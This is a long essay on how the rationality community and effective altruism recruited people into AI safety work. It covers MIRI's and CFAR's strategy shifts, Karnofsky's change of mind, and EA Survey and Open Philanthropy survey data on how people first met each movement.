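- Somebody had to start making technical progress, and he thought nobody else would.
- He expected to learn some things about strategy only by trying to design safe systems.
- Technical problems attracted the very ablest thinkers more easily than strategy did, and once they had come they could think about strategy too. He was already starting a reading group, with some workshop participants, on the draft of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
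- Academics took more interest in technical work.
- MIRI had spent most of its history on strategy research, community-building and rationality training, and groups "like CFAR and CEA and FHI" were now doing these things.

In the last reason, Muehlhauser named three jobs and three groups, and the groups did different work. Because one of them was CEA, an effective altruist organisation, this could be read as evidence that effective altruism replaced the rationality community. But the training went to CFAR, MIRI's own offshoot. MIRI stopped offering it because a specialist had taken it over, and people could still get it from CFAR.

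The exchange supports at most the claim that CEA took over some of MIRI's recruiting. Without CEA, MIRI might have kept more of the community-building itself or passed more of it to CFAR. CEA and 80,000 Hours would have replaced training only if MIRI's leaders had thought it was less worth doing because those groups were bringing in people without it. Neither leader said this, although Karnofsky would have been a sympathetic listener. Muehlhauser also had some incentive to present MIRI as focused, because he was talking to three critics, one of whom helped direct a great deal of charitable money.

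Steinhardt was unconvinced by the emphasis on attracting the most intelligent people. He thought that people have different relevant skills, and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the problem. He also suggested that technical work and outreach could partly substitute for each other. If researchers could make a system safe late in its development, they would need to persuade fewer AI developers to change how they worked. If safety had to be built in from the beginning, as MIRI believed, the technical problem would be easier but somebody would have to do much more outreach. This was a problem for MIRI, which was handing its outreach to others, unless it meant to build the AI itself.

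### A new audience

While MIRI was passing its community work to other groups, it was also trying to win over effective altruists. In June 2013 Muehlhauser wrote *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism*, which defended MIRI's research in the movement's own terms. It made the familiar argument from the importance of humanity's long-run future to the importance of AI. Muehlhauser took the case for the long-run future's importance from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis. To explain why AI matters to that future, he compared superintelligent AI to a probe sent to distant solar systems before the expansion of the universe puts them out of reach. Events on Earth can affect those systems only by changing the contents of the probe. Similarly, he thought, our effects on the far future may have to come almost entirely through our effects on AI.

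He called this a rough sketch and listed ways it could fail. He thought the most doubtful and least explored premise was that Friendly AI research is the most promising way to improve how machine intelligence develops. He named alternatives that might be better, including strategy research, better technological forecasting, better science in general, and "improving and spreading effective altruism and rationality". He listed the two movements as a single item, which would have been odd if he had come to regard effective altruism as a better substitute for rationality training.

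He also listed the LessWrong community, along with GiveWell, CEA and Peter Singer, among those who had brought effective altruism more publicity and better research. In a footnote he cited more than a dozen essays on efficient charity, many of them from LessWrong, on questions such as whether to split donations across several charities and how to separate giving that feels good from giving that does the most good. MIRI had an interest in claiming some of the credit, but the essays were public, and they support the view that effective altruism came partly from the rationality community, at least in its ideas.

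MIRI then presented its work at the Effective Altruism Summit in Oakland, where Muehlhauser counted more than sixty effective altruists. In a newsletter afterwards, he told MIRI's supporters that the world needed "more effective altruists, of all kinds". He described Friendly AI research as a direct effort to make advanced AI turn out well, and spreading rationality and effective altruism as an indirect one, because it would influence the setting in which people built powerful AI. He gave this as part of the reason for creating CFAR. The same newsletter opened a fundraiser in which donors would match up to $200,000 in gifts, so he also had a financial reason to appeal to a wide audience.

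The sixty people at the Summit were far too few to replace LessWrong's readers as a source of recruits, but some of them were very important. Karnofsky spoke there about existential risk, and Yudkowsky said the following January that he knew Karnofsky's opinions on the subject mostly from the Summit. In 2013, the new movement may have been more useful to MIRI for meeting donors and their advisers than for finding mathematicians.

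Two years later the two were much closer. In *AI and Effective Altruism*, written for a 2015 conference, MIRI explained that it belonged with effective altruists because both chose their work by similar criteria. It also conceded that most effective altruists worked on other problems. MIRI did not want donations from people who thought an AI disaster very unlikely and gave "just in case". It considered disaster highly probable if nobody acted, and it expected effective altruists who strongly disagreed about where AI was heading to work on something else. This makes the EA route narrower than the movement's size suggests, because a person could accept all of its moral principles and still have no reason to join MIRI.

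Muehlhauser's career does not fit neatly into either route. That June he had left his job running MIRI, an AI safety organisation, for the Open Philanthropy Project, where he first investigated nutrition science and other possible areas for funding.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky's views changed slowly. In January 2014 he met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky again, and the transcript is Open Philanthropy's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014). He was interested in global catastrophic risks, a broader class than existential risks because it includes disasters that most people would survive. About half of his team's short investigations into possible causes to fund had concerned such risks. He saw little point in drawing a sharp line between catastrophe and extinction. Industrial growth has lasted a tiny part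 of human history and nobody fully understands why it started, so a disaster that stopped it might be about as frightening as one that killed everybody.

Yudkowsky replied that if the future is worth one unit, an event with a 90% chance of destroying it is ninety times as bad as an event with a 1% chance. Karnofsky agreed with the arithmetic, but thought the probabilities of extinction were low in general and too uncertain to support such fine distinctions. Yudkowsky then drew a diagram with two branches, one for business as usual and one for "something weird happens". He thought people who worried about extinction expected both the greatest dangers and the way to the stars to lie on the weird branch, and he gave self-improving AI as an example. Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that the risks his team had examined were "knowably" not the ones that mattered.

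By September 2016 Karnofsky agreed with them about much more. In a post, "Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About", he explained that he had first heard of the problem in 2007 and had been puzzled that so few AI experts were worried. He had guessed that they had good reasons they didn't bother to explain, perhaps including the difference between tools and agents. He gave up this guess after getting to know AI researchers better, seeing how people received *Superintelligence*, and hearing reports from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. The second of his three changes was that he had become more favourable to many of the ideas common among effective altruists.

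He credited Bostrom, the conference and the AI researchers. Two of these had ties to the rationality community. Bostrom had discussed AI risk with Yudkowsky and his colleagues for years. In late 2016 a commenter on LessWrong claimed that the Future of Life Institute had been able to hold its conference because it had many volunteers inspired by CFAR and leaders who had attended CFAR workshops. The commenter also said that the conference led Elon Musk to pledge $10 million to AI safety. The commenter was defending CFAR and offered no figures, but the claim is specific, and CFAR's account of its alumni also includes founders of the institute.

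Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences when he wrote his critique in 2012, and they had not persuaded him to fund MIRI. He seems to have changed his mind because he learned that the experts had no good answer. His example counts against the idea that people who absorb the lessons on reasoning will accept the case about AI, though he is only one reader and, by his own account, agreed with most of the lessons before he read them. His change of mind had large consequences. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and began to give much more to it, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

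### CFAR turns to AI safety

CFAR was already doing some work on AI in 2015. That year it ran a three-week summer programme for MIRI, which Timelines Wiki describes as relatively successful at recruiting MIRI staff, and the Future of Life Institute recommended it for a grant of $111,757 to hold a workshop for 45 promising AI students. On 3 December 2016, *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (Salamon, 2016) announced that CFAR cared a great deal about AI safety and would try to improve the thinking of the fairly small groups of people working on existential risk.

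She gave an organisational reason and a reason to do with AI. The first was that CFAR wanted a simple, clear mission. She compared the change to Muehlhauser's at the Singularity Institute, where he had replaced chaos with a structure that people could understand. The second was that CFAR believed the field was held back more by the quality of its collective thinking than by the number of people who said they supported it. In CFAR's view, nobody yet had opinions about how to make AI safe that were good enough to copy, so spreading opinions would not solve the problem.

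CFAR had chosen three groups to concentrate on:

- graduate students, researchers and project managers in AI who cared about the problem and wanted to think better
- students and others connected with effective altruism who wanted to direct their careers to the greatest good
- "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works, even in a domain as confusing as AI safety

The second group is the best evidence in CFAR's own documents of how it saw the new movement. Three years after the Summit, CFAR treated effective altruists as students who needed its training. This fits the view that the two movements complemented each other. If effective altruism had fully replaced the rationality community, CFAR would have had no reason to teach people who already wanted to do good.

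But the indirect strategy had also lost half of its original purpose, which was to find people for a problem that hardly anyone had heard of. By late 2016, as Salamon noted, *The Economist*, *Newsweek* and President Obama were discussing AI safety, and eight thousand people had signed an open letter about it. CFAR no longer had to teach strangers and hope that some of them would discover the subject. It could teach people who already knew about it, some of whom it could find through effective altruism. CFAR still believed in teaching people to reason, but it relied much less on that teaching to recruit them.

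Salamon called the approach "Brier boosting", in contrast to boosting the signal of one's own opinions. A Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. In its simplest version, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If it rains, a 90% forecast of rain scores 0.01 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. A reader pointed out that lower scores are better, so boosting them would literally mean making forecasts less accurate. CFAR was promising to help people reach their own conclusions, and its critics doubted that it would.

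### The argument about cause neutrality

Several people told Salamon that they thought AI safety was incredibly important and that CFAR should therefore stay cause-neutral, teaching people without favouring any particular cause. They thought an open focus on AI would put off some of the people AI safety needed. For example, a commenter on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* had attended the May workshop partly because CFAR was, or at least pretended to be, separate from MIRI. The commenter fully supported rationality as a project but was very sceptical of much of MIRI's work and embarrassed by the image of AI safety among friends. While CFAR was neutral, such a sceptic would at least spend some days among people who could make the case for AI safety.

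A lawyer who had attended the first camp in 2011 objected at greater length and said he would probably stop his modest donations. He argued that if CFAR's staff believed AI mattered most, and taught and socialised with people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover and promote only methods of reasoning that supported that belief. Students would then learn the best tools that also encouraged people to work on AI, which might not be the best tools available. CFAR would also miss techniques that other kinds of people might have invented.

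He added that AI safety was a poor subject on which to test whether a technique works, because it is very hard to tell whether anybody has reduced the risk from AI. By contrast, anyone working on global warming can look up the average temperature, and someone who spends ten years on nuclear proliferation without securing a single warhead knows that they have failed. He thought it would be reasonable to hold two seminars a quarter for AI researchers and two for the public. He objected to holding all four for the researchers, because he thought the benefit of the extra two would be smaller than the loss to CFAR from no longer learning from anyone else.

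Others answered that the benefit of a shared focus does not depend on the number of seminars. If everyone in a group is committed to AI safety, and they all know this about one another and know that the others know it too, they can make plans that rely on one another. They argued that an organisation that presents itself as neutral cannot offer this. Someone suggested splitting the two jobs between CFAR and a new group, as Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell. Salamon doubted that there was enough money and staff for a good independent rationality organisation. However, she reported that Galef was starting a small project under CFAR that would take no position on AI and would hold structured conversations between effective altruists and people in technology and universities.

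Salamon also promised to keep part of the old neutrality. She told one reader that CFAR would continue its general workshops, partly because it valued an independent rationality community and partly because it still depended on the revenue. In a follow-up nine days later, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, Salamon (2016) said that staff would give participants all the information they would want from their own point of view, even if staff thought some of it misleading. Staff would also introduce participants to skilled thinkers regardless of what those thinkers believed, and would do nothing to participants that would work less well if the participants knew the reasoning behind it.

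The last promise is demanding and protects participants well, but it does not address the lawyer's worry about which techniques CFAR would invent and keep. Staff can be completely open about an exercise and still have chosen it because it tends to produce concern about AI. Salamon's later doubts about internal double crux suggest that the lawyer had identified a real danger.

He was also disappointed because he had hoped in 2011 for rationalist tycoons, Olympians, professors and mayors, whose success would attract money and talent to the project. Five years later he saw some reasonably happy families, an annual holiday party and a couple of research institutes. Someone replied that he was leaving out several start-ups and the many parts of effective altruism that had benefited from CFAR and from Yudkowsky's writing. A couple of research institutes might have satisfied a donor who cared only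 about AI safety, but they were a poor result for someone who had been promised a general art of winning.

### Motives and alternatives

Zolayvar (2016), in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, wrote that CFAR had been cause-neutral and now focused partly on AI. Salamon objected to this description but could not say exactly why. She thought CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and admitted that she had not found a clear way to express this.

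Some years later she said more directly that AI had remained a substantial motive for her after CFAR removed it from its official programme, though she thought it was not one for Galef and some of the others. This motive affected how hard she tried to keep control of the organisation and whom she admitted to workshops. It was also why she wanted classes on Bayes' theorem, which she believed would help people follow the argument about AI. She had already partly apologised in 2016, writing that she had "goofed" with Galef and Valentine Smith, who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation. She blamed the mistake on poor planning more than on strategy.

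CFAR's public statements from 2013 therefore left out one founder's main reason for being there. Similarly, somebody at MIRI or CFAR may have privately decided that effective altruism would now take over finding researchers, but written about focus and specialisation instead. Money could also have mattered. According to Timelines Wiki, Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 in July 2016. That was the year Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, and five months before CFAR announced its own change. Salamon did not give this as a reason, and CFAR had cared about AI long before Open Philanthropy did, but an organisation that depends on a funder can notice the funder's preferences without being told.

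It is even harder to say what would have happened without effective altruism. CFAR would have lost one of its three groups of students and some of its donors, and might have had to sell more places to people who wanted to improve their own lives. MIRI would probably have been affected less. Only the last of the five reasons Muehlhauser gave for moving to technical research depended on other organisations. He might well have made the same decision without CFAR and CEA to take over the older work. MIRI would then have stopped training people in rationality, and nobody would have replaced it.

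## Surveys of how people first met each movement

In May 2014 two effective altruist groups, .impact and Charity Science, released the first EA Survey. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Hurford, Reese and colleagues) reports that 813 respondents called themselves effective altruists, and that 255 of them had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. Another 119 had heard of it from a friend, 82 from Giving What We Can and 41 from 80,000 Hours, while three wrote in CFAR. Three is a small number given that the survey went out on CFAR's alumni mailing list, but most alumni had probably read LessWrong before considering a workshop. At this stage the rationality community seems to have introduced people to effective altruism mainly through its writing.

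Later surveys have repeated the question, most recently in 2024. They are good evidence of how much effective altruism recruited from LessWrong, but much weaker evidence about the rationality route as a whole, because they would leave out anyone who read the Sequences and went to work at MIRI without taking an interest in effective altruism.

### The sample of 2014

Nobody has a list of effective altruists to sample at random, so the organisers advertised the survey wherever they could. They posted it on LessWrong and in most of the movement's Facebook groups. Slate Star Codex shared it, and it circulated on the MIRI and Leverage Research mailing lists. GiveWell and CEA did not distribute it, partly because the organisers had planned badly. Tracked links show that 288 of the effective altruists came to the survey from LessWrong and 165 from the main EA Facebook group.

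This must have inflated LessWrong's share. Giving What We Can had 644 members that November, but only 72 respondents reported giving a tenth of their income. Many members were students, so fewer than 644 were giving that much, but the survey probably still missed a large part of the group. Those who worked on the survey disagreed about how serious the problem was. Hurford, Reese and Tom Ash thought they had done the best anyone could at the time, while Gregory Lewis and Bernadette Young, who had commented on the analysis, did not think so.

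The tracked links are also only a rough guide to where people found the survey. Only 45% of people who used the LessWrong link said they had found the survey on LessWrong. Some may have got the link from a friend, and others may have seen the survey in several places. If many people read both LessWrong and the Facebook group, the two audiences were less separate than the labels suggest.

Even so, LessWrong was probably one of the largest sources. Half its count would still be slightly more than the count for friends. 80,000 Hours had also surveyed its own members, who had no particular reason to come from LessWrong, and LessWrong ranked second in that survey, behind CEA.

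A 2013 LessWrong survey provides another check, one that does not depend on where anyone advertised the EA Survey. Hurford and colleagues counted 432 self-described effective altruists in it, or 35% of those who answered the question. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that there were between one and two thousand effective altruists in the world. If both figures are right, between a fifth and two fifths of all effective altruists answered the LessWrong survey, which suggests a heavy overlap between the two movements. However, Todd may have used a stricter definition, and a LessWrong reader may have heard of effective altruism somewhere else.

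### LessWrong's share since then

The table gives the share of people who named each source, among those who answered the question.

| Survey | Sample | LessWrong | 80,000 Hours | Friend or personal contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 745 | 34% | 6% | 16% |
| 2018 | 2,593 | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| 2019 | 2,137 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 14% |
| 2020 | 1,912 | 8.2% | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| 2022 | over 3,500 | declining | 13.5% | 22.6% |
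| 2024 | 2,078 | about 6–7% | 15.8% | 17.9% |

The sample sizes for 2022 and 2024 cover the whole survey, including a few people who will have skipped this question. The 2014 figure for LessWrong is 31% counting everyone who skipped the question, and 39% leaving out both them and those who chose "other", as later comparisons do. The 2020 LessWrong figure is based on a slightly smaller group of 1,839 people and comes from *Engagement*, part of the analysis by Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that now runs the survey. The 2024 figure is an estimate from the shares among men (7.7%) and women (3.6%).

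Other sources were growing. Local and university groups rose from 3% in 2015 to about 8% in 2024, and podcasts rose from 5.6% in 2019 to 7.3% in 2020. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* listed LessWrong, GiveWell, Facebook and Giving What We Can among the declining sources.

Giving What We Can's share of answers fell even further than LessWrong's, from 11% in 2014 to 1.7% in 2020, although its membership was still growing. Part of the fall came from relabelling, because its local chapters became EA groups around 2017. A falling share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a source has become less effective. A commenter on the 2022 results also pointed to money, since LessWrong was competing with organisations that could advertise. By this commenter's count, Open Philanthropy had spent at least $211 million on building a community concerned with the long-term future, and 80,000 Hours had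 spent $2.6 million on marketing in 2022 alone.

All these percentages include people who joined many years earlier, so they change slowly when recruitment changes. Sorting respondents by the year they joined shows the change more clearly. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, LessWrong accounted for a very large share of newcomers until about 2015. After that, both its share and the number of people it brought in fell, while most other sources were still growing. 80,000 Hours introduced 9% of those who joined in 2016, 13% in 2017 and 25% in the first half of 2018.

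Moss, Schmiess and Reinstein found in *EA Survey 2020* that 17.1% of people who joined effective altruism in 2020 had first heard of it from a personal contact, 16.5% from 80,000 Hours and 15.2% from a podcast. More than half of the podcast group named the presenter Sam Harris, who had interviewed MacAskill. In 2024, 24.6% of the most recent newcomers had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours.

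These figures are less exact than they look. Among people who joined in 2018, 25% named 80,000 Hours in that year's survey, but only 17% did in the 2019 survey. The 2018 survey took place partway through the year, and some recruits may have left before the next one, but an eight-point difference is still a reason for caution about any single year's figures.

By 2020 the sampling problem had also reversed, with a quarter of respondents reaching the survey through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers 80,000 Hours' share of first contacts from 12.8% to about 8%. Moss and colleagues called this exclusion an extreme over-correction, because people who discovered the movement through 80,000 Hours are naturally more likely to hear about the survey there too. Still, comparing 2014 with 2020 exaggerates the change, because the earlier sample was tilted towards LessWrong and the later one towards 80,000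 Hours. Sorting one survey's respondents by the year they joined avoids most of this problem, and LessWrong's share still declines.

The decline also looks smaller if Slate Star Codex, the rationality community's other large blog, is included. Its share rose as LessWrong's fell, which Rethink Priorities took as a possible sign of continued recruitment from the "rationalist diaspora". Together, the two blogs introduced about 17% of respondents to effective altruism in the 2018 survey, 16% in 2019 and 13.5% in 2020. In 2024 the total was about 15%, including 8.4% for Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. Astral Codex Ten had referred many people to the survey, and its share falls to 4.6% when they are excluded. Rationalist writing therefore lost perhaps half or two thirds of its share over the decade, compared with about four fifths for LessWrong alone.

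### Age, sex and work

Hurford and colleagues compared groups of people who reached the 2014 survey through different links, both with each other and with the effective altruists in the 2013 LessWrong survey. Incomes are medians in dollars and exclude students.

| | 2013 LessWrong survey, effective altruists | 2014, LessWrong link | 2014, EA Facebook link | 2014, contacted personally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
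| Mean age | 25.0 | 27.2 | 25.2 | 27.4 |
| Male | 89.5% | 84.5% | 76.7% | 70.1% |
| Student | 46.1% | 33.0% | 53.4% | 45.2% |
| Income | 40,000 | 50,000 | 29,400 | 19,091 |
| Vegetarian or vegan | 23.4% | 21.2% | 35.2% | 28.9% |

The clearest difference is in sex. In the 2014 survey, 75% of effective altruists overall were male, compared with 85% and 90% of the two LessWrong groups. The gap persisted in 2024, when men were about twice as likely as women to have first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong and nearly three times as likely to have heard of it through Astral Codex Ten. Women were more likely than men to have heard of it through friends, 80,000 Hours and local groups. A movement that recruited only through rationalist writing would presumably have had fewer women.

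The people who came through the LessWrong link also had higher incomes, and more of them had left university. This would fit a readership with many programmers, but the comparison did not include occupations or test whether these people could do technical research. The two LessWrong samples differ from each other in age and student status about as much as they differ from the Facebook group, so little can be concluded from either measure.

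Of the 628 people in the 2014 sample who gave a career plan, 214 meant to earn money in order to give it away, 166 were aiming at research (in any academic field), and 91 intended to work for a non-profit. At that time a new effective altruist was more likely to become a donor than a researcher of any kind, so the number of people joining the movement would have been a poor guide to the number entering AI safety.

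The respondents' donations and causes reflect both movements. Seventy-seven gave to MIRI, 45 to CFAR and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. They could select as many causes as they liked, and 579 selected poverty, 411 rationality and 332 AI risk. About half of these effective altruists therefore considered better reasoning a cause worth supporting, though the LessWrong readers in the sample must have raised that share.

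### AI risk and engagement

If LessWrong introduced people to AI risk before they met effective altruism, those people should care about it more than people who came in through Singer or GiveWell. The 2014 survey results only weakly support this. Among respondents who used the LessWrong link, 45.5% supported work on existential risk, compared with 40.0% of those from the Facebook group and 33.9% of those contacted personally. For work on poverty, the figures were 65.6%, 75.8% and 71.1%. Hurford and colleagues mark the difference in support for existential risk work as highly statistically significant in a table, but say in the text that it was not significant.

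But the link someone used to reach a survey is a poor measure of how they first heard of the movement, and the 2018 data on first contact show a much larger difference. Of the people who supported work on AI risk, 26% had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, compared with 12% of the whole sample. These figures imply that people who came through LessWrong were roughly two and a half times as likely to support this work as those who came by another route (26/12 divided by 74/88).

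No other source stood out, so the gap was probably about as large for GiveWell, Giving What We Can and Singer. Supporters of work on poverty showed the opposite pattern, with smaller differences. Still, 74% of the people who supported work on AI risk came from somewhere other than LessWrong.

Respondents also rate their own engagement with effective altruism, from none to heavy involvement, such as helping to run a group or working for an EA organisation. Rethink Priorities used the 2020 data to estimate how engagement varies with where respondents first heard of the movement, among those of similar age, sex, location and time in it. The comparison group consists of people who named a minor source or could not remember one. An odds ratio of 0.8 means the odds of being at a higher level of engagement are a fifth lower than in that group.

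| First heard through | People | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | 32 | 0.61 | 0.30–1.28 |
| LessWrong | 151 | 0.79 | 0.56–1.12 |
| TED talk | 82 | 1.22 | 0.79–1.88 |
| GiveWell | 45 | 1.23 | 0.68–2.21 |
| Slate Star Codex | 97 | 0.48 | 0.32–0.73 |

TED talks are the closest category here to one for Singer, because 78% of the people who gave details of a TED talk the year before mentioned him. On the central estimates, people who came through LessWrong were less engaged than those who came through GiveWell or a TED talk and more engaged than those from Giving What We Can, but the intervals overlap so much that these differences could easily be chance. Only the result for Slate Star Codex is clear, with its readers having about half the odds of the comparison group.

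This result does not necessarily mean that the rationality community is a weak route into AI safety work, because the question was about engagement with effective altruism. A reader of either blog may already belong to another community and see no need to attend EA conferences. Such a person could work on AI safety full time and still report only modest engagement.

An earlier analysis using other measures also found little difference between sources. A second article from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* found that members of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, had come disproportionately through LessWrong. Forum members made up a fifth of respondents. However, LessWrong did most of its recruiting in the early years, and people who have been involved for longer are more likely to join the Forum. The number of Forum members from each source correlated closely (0.93) with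 the number of recruits from that source. More than half of the people from each source had changed their career plans because of effective altruism or expected to.

People who stop answering the surveys make all of these comparisons harder. Most LessWrong readers might lose interest in effective altruism unless they become deeply involved, while GiveWell donors might keep answering surveys for years with little involvement. LessWrong would then appear to produce very engaged people simply because its less involved readers had stopped answering. Researchers could check this by following individuals across surveys, but few respondents leave an email address, and Rethink Priorities could trace a person through only 1.3 surveys on average.

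### Descent and overlap

The surveys support the view that effective altruism partly descends from the rationality community. Even with a generous allowance for the sampling problem, LessWrong introduced a large minority of the early members. Some of those members told their friends, who appear in later surveys under "personal contact". If a third of the friends who introduced the 2022 respondents had themselves come through LessWrong, the site would have indirectly brought in another seven or eight percent of that year's respondents. The one-third figure comes from the 2014 sample, so it is almost certainly too high for 2022, but the true contribution is unlikely to be zero.

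The categories also hide other links, because respondents have to choose only one even if their first contact involved a story, the website where its readers gather and a friend who recommended both. In 2019, about one in ten of the people who gave details of how they found GiveWell mentioned LessWrong, as did a fifth of those who had named Slate Star Codex. Of the LessWrong group, 24% mentioned HPMOR, and many others mentioned a meetup or an event. In 2022, HPMOR ranked third among the books that introduced people to effective altruism, behind those by Singer and MacAskill.

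The surveys also ask what was important for getting involved, and respondents can choose several answers. In 2019, only 2.5% of respondents had first heard of the movement through Giving What We Can, but 25% said it had helped them get involved. The share citing LessWrong as important fell from 44% in 2014 to about 20% by 2017 and then stayed there, while the share who had first heard of the movement through LessWrong kept falling. By 2024, about three times as many respondents cited LessWrong as important for getting involved as had first heard of the movement there. The share citing 80,000 Hours as important rose from about 20% in 2014 to 59% in 2024.

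This is some evidence that the movements complement each other, because many people who arrived by another route later found LessWrong useful. But LessWrong may have helped them to think, or only given them a place to talk to people who already agreed with them. In 2024 respondents chose nearly four influences on average, and they were not asked which of these were necessary.

Many people also change their minds about causes after they join. About 60% of those who prioritized the long-term future had previously put another cause first. In the 2020 data, 38% of the least engaged respondents gave their highest rating to a long-term cause, such as AI risk, compared with 58% of the most engaged. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, the average rating of AI risk had risen since 2015 and that of global poverty had fallen. These shifts may reflect changes in who belongs to the movement as well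 as in members' opinions. Still, a student who joins because of malaria nets and turns to AI three years later came through the EA route even if LessWrong changed their mind, and the question about first contact would miss LessWrong's influence.

The surveys are less helpful for judging how much the two movements overlap. The number of respondents who joined effective altruism each year was still growing when LessWrong's contribution began to shrink, so effective altruism could clearly find recruits without LessWrong. But they may not have been the same people LessWrong would have brought in.

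Some people would probably have found effective altruism by another route. Among those who first heard of it through 80,000 Hours in 2022, the largest group had already been looking for something similar, for example by typing "ethical careers" into a search engine. Without 80,000 Hours, someone searching that actively might well have found GiveWell or a student group. A LessWrong reader who came for the essays on probability and then became interested in an argument about charity was not looking for effective altruism, so it is harder to name another way they would have found it.

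## Surveys of people already working on AI risk

The EA Surveys cover people who call themselves effective altruists, most of whom will never work on AI. A donor who wants more AI safety researchers would learn more by asking people who already do the work what brought them to it. Open Philanthropy did something close to this between September and November 2020, when it asked 217 people about their life stories and about 34 organisations, writings and meeting places that might have influenced them. Most of the 217 were doing, or interested in doing, longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future.

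The respondents to *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) were a wider group than people in AI safety. Rose sorted them by the work they seemed likely to pursue. Three of the categories were for AI: technical research, policy, and a mixed category for forecasting and other jobs at AI companies. The other categories included general policy, research on priorities, and "meta" work, such as community-building for the rationality and effective altruism movements. About 15% of respondents had a clear interest or experience in two or more areas, so Rose used judgement to place them. Many others had not settled on a direction, partly because they were young.

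### Whom the funder asked

Open Philanthropy asked advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable. As a rough guide, an adviser should be willing to give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being permanently barred from the field. The adviser's opinion of the person's career also had to have risen substantially since mid-2017. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take the survey and offered each $200 or a donation of that size. Nearly 90% responded, although the questions probably took about three hours.

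So few people declined that their absence can't have distorted the results much. The choice of whom to invite matters more, because advisers could recommend only people they knew, and some advisers worked at organisations on the list of 34. A machine learning researcher with no friends in either movement was unlikely to get an invitation. The survey is therefore useful for comparing the two movements' influence on people within the funder's network, but of little use for estimating how many people enter AI safety without either.

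The network may also have leaned towards effective altruism. Respondents were much more engaged with it than those in the 2020 EA Survey, which asked the same question. Open Philanthropy may therefore have missed rationalists with no interest in effective altruism, as the EA Surveys did.

Open Philanthropy then gave each respondent a weight for the expected altruistic value of their career, so that one person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with weights of 50. One adviser rated all 217 respondents, including many the adviser did not know, and others supplied their own ratings where they disagreed. Most weights were below 100, and a few were far higher. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights because they'd had time to do something impressive.

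A donor has good reason to want such weights, since one excellent researcher may be worth several ordinary ones. But Open Philanthropy had already used its own judgment to choose the sample, and the weights rely on that judgment again. They made only a moderate difference to most results, and the main results hardly changed when Open Philanthropy left out everyone with a weight of 25 or less, roughly the bottom 30%.

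### Four ways to measure an influence

The survey began with open questions. Respondents thought back over their lives since their early teens and listed whatever had raised their expected positive impact above that of peers with similar abilities and backgrounds. They then picked the four most important. They gave 867 answers in total, ranging from medical school to a generally altruistic mindset.

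Respondents then saw the list of 34 influences and rated each one they knew. An influence scored 1 point if it had slightly helped them to have a positive impact, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot. Hindrances scored −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could use "a lot" at most three times for help and three times for hindrance. If someone gave an influence two ratings, Open Philanthropy averaged them. Finally, respondents named the three influences on the list that had helped them most.

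These answers gave four measures:

- an influence's share of the 867 top factors
- the share of respondents who mentioned it anywhere in their open answers
- its share of all the net points
- its share of the choices when respondents named their top three from the list

The measures favour different kinds of influence. A website that slightly helps ten people gets as many points as a workshop that transforms one person's career, but the workshop is more likely to be listed among someone's top factors.

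Showing people a list also changed their answers a great deal. Open Philanthropy, which had put itself on the list, ranked first or second on the two measures that used the list and thirteenth or fifteenth on the two that used open answers. Local and student groups ranked first or tied for first in the open answers, but fourth or seventh with the list. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth chose an influence from the list over one they had earlier placed among their top factors.

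Some of this may be politeness, because Open Philanthropy could see who had written each answer and funded many of the groups it was asking about. It advised readers to more or less ignore its own ranking and to give the four measures about equal weight. The open-ended answers seem safer for comparing the movements, because respondents had not yet seen a list on which they could tick familiar names.

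But the counts from the open answers are also small. CEA, CFAR and FHI took the third to fifth places in the unweighted ranking, although fewer than 16 people named each of them among their top factors, so a few different answers could have changed their order.

### Results by route

Open Philanthropy did not want to rank organisations in public, so Rose sorted the most successful influences into two tiers. The top tier, which did well on nearly every measure, consisted of 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and university EA groups, FHI, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong were in the second tier because they matched the top tier on some measures but fell well behind on others.

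OpenAI received credit mainly as an employer. Its staff tended to say it had increased their impact, and they also tended to have high weights. CFAR received credit for its main workshops and for the programmes for computer scientists and summer fellows that it ran with MIRI. When a respondent named one of the joint programmes, Open Philanthropy split the credit equally between CFAR and MIRI, as Salamon had recommended.

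Four of the seven top entries (80,000 Hours, CEA, the groups and Singer) belong to effective altruism. Only Yudkowsky's writing clearly belongs to the rationality community. Bostrom and his institute, FHI, are hard to place because they had close ties to both movements and had been writing about existential risk before effective altruism had a name. Counting them with the rationality community makes the split four to three. A count of entries is crude, though, because the tiers do not show how far apart the entries were.

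In the survey, the highest-scoring influences got only about forty times as many points as the lowest-scoring, and none got more than a tenth of the total. Open Philanthropy had previously thought that a few efforts might prove more than a hundred times as important as the others. The result makes it less likely that a donor could safely pick one programme and drop the rest.

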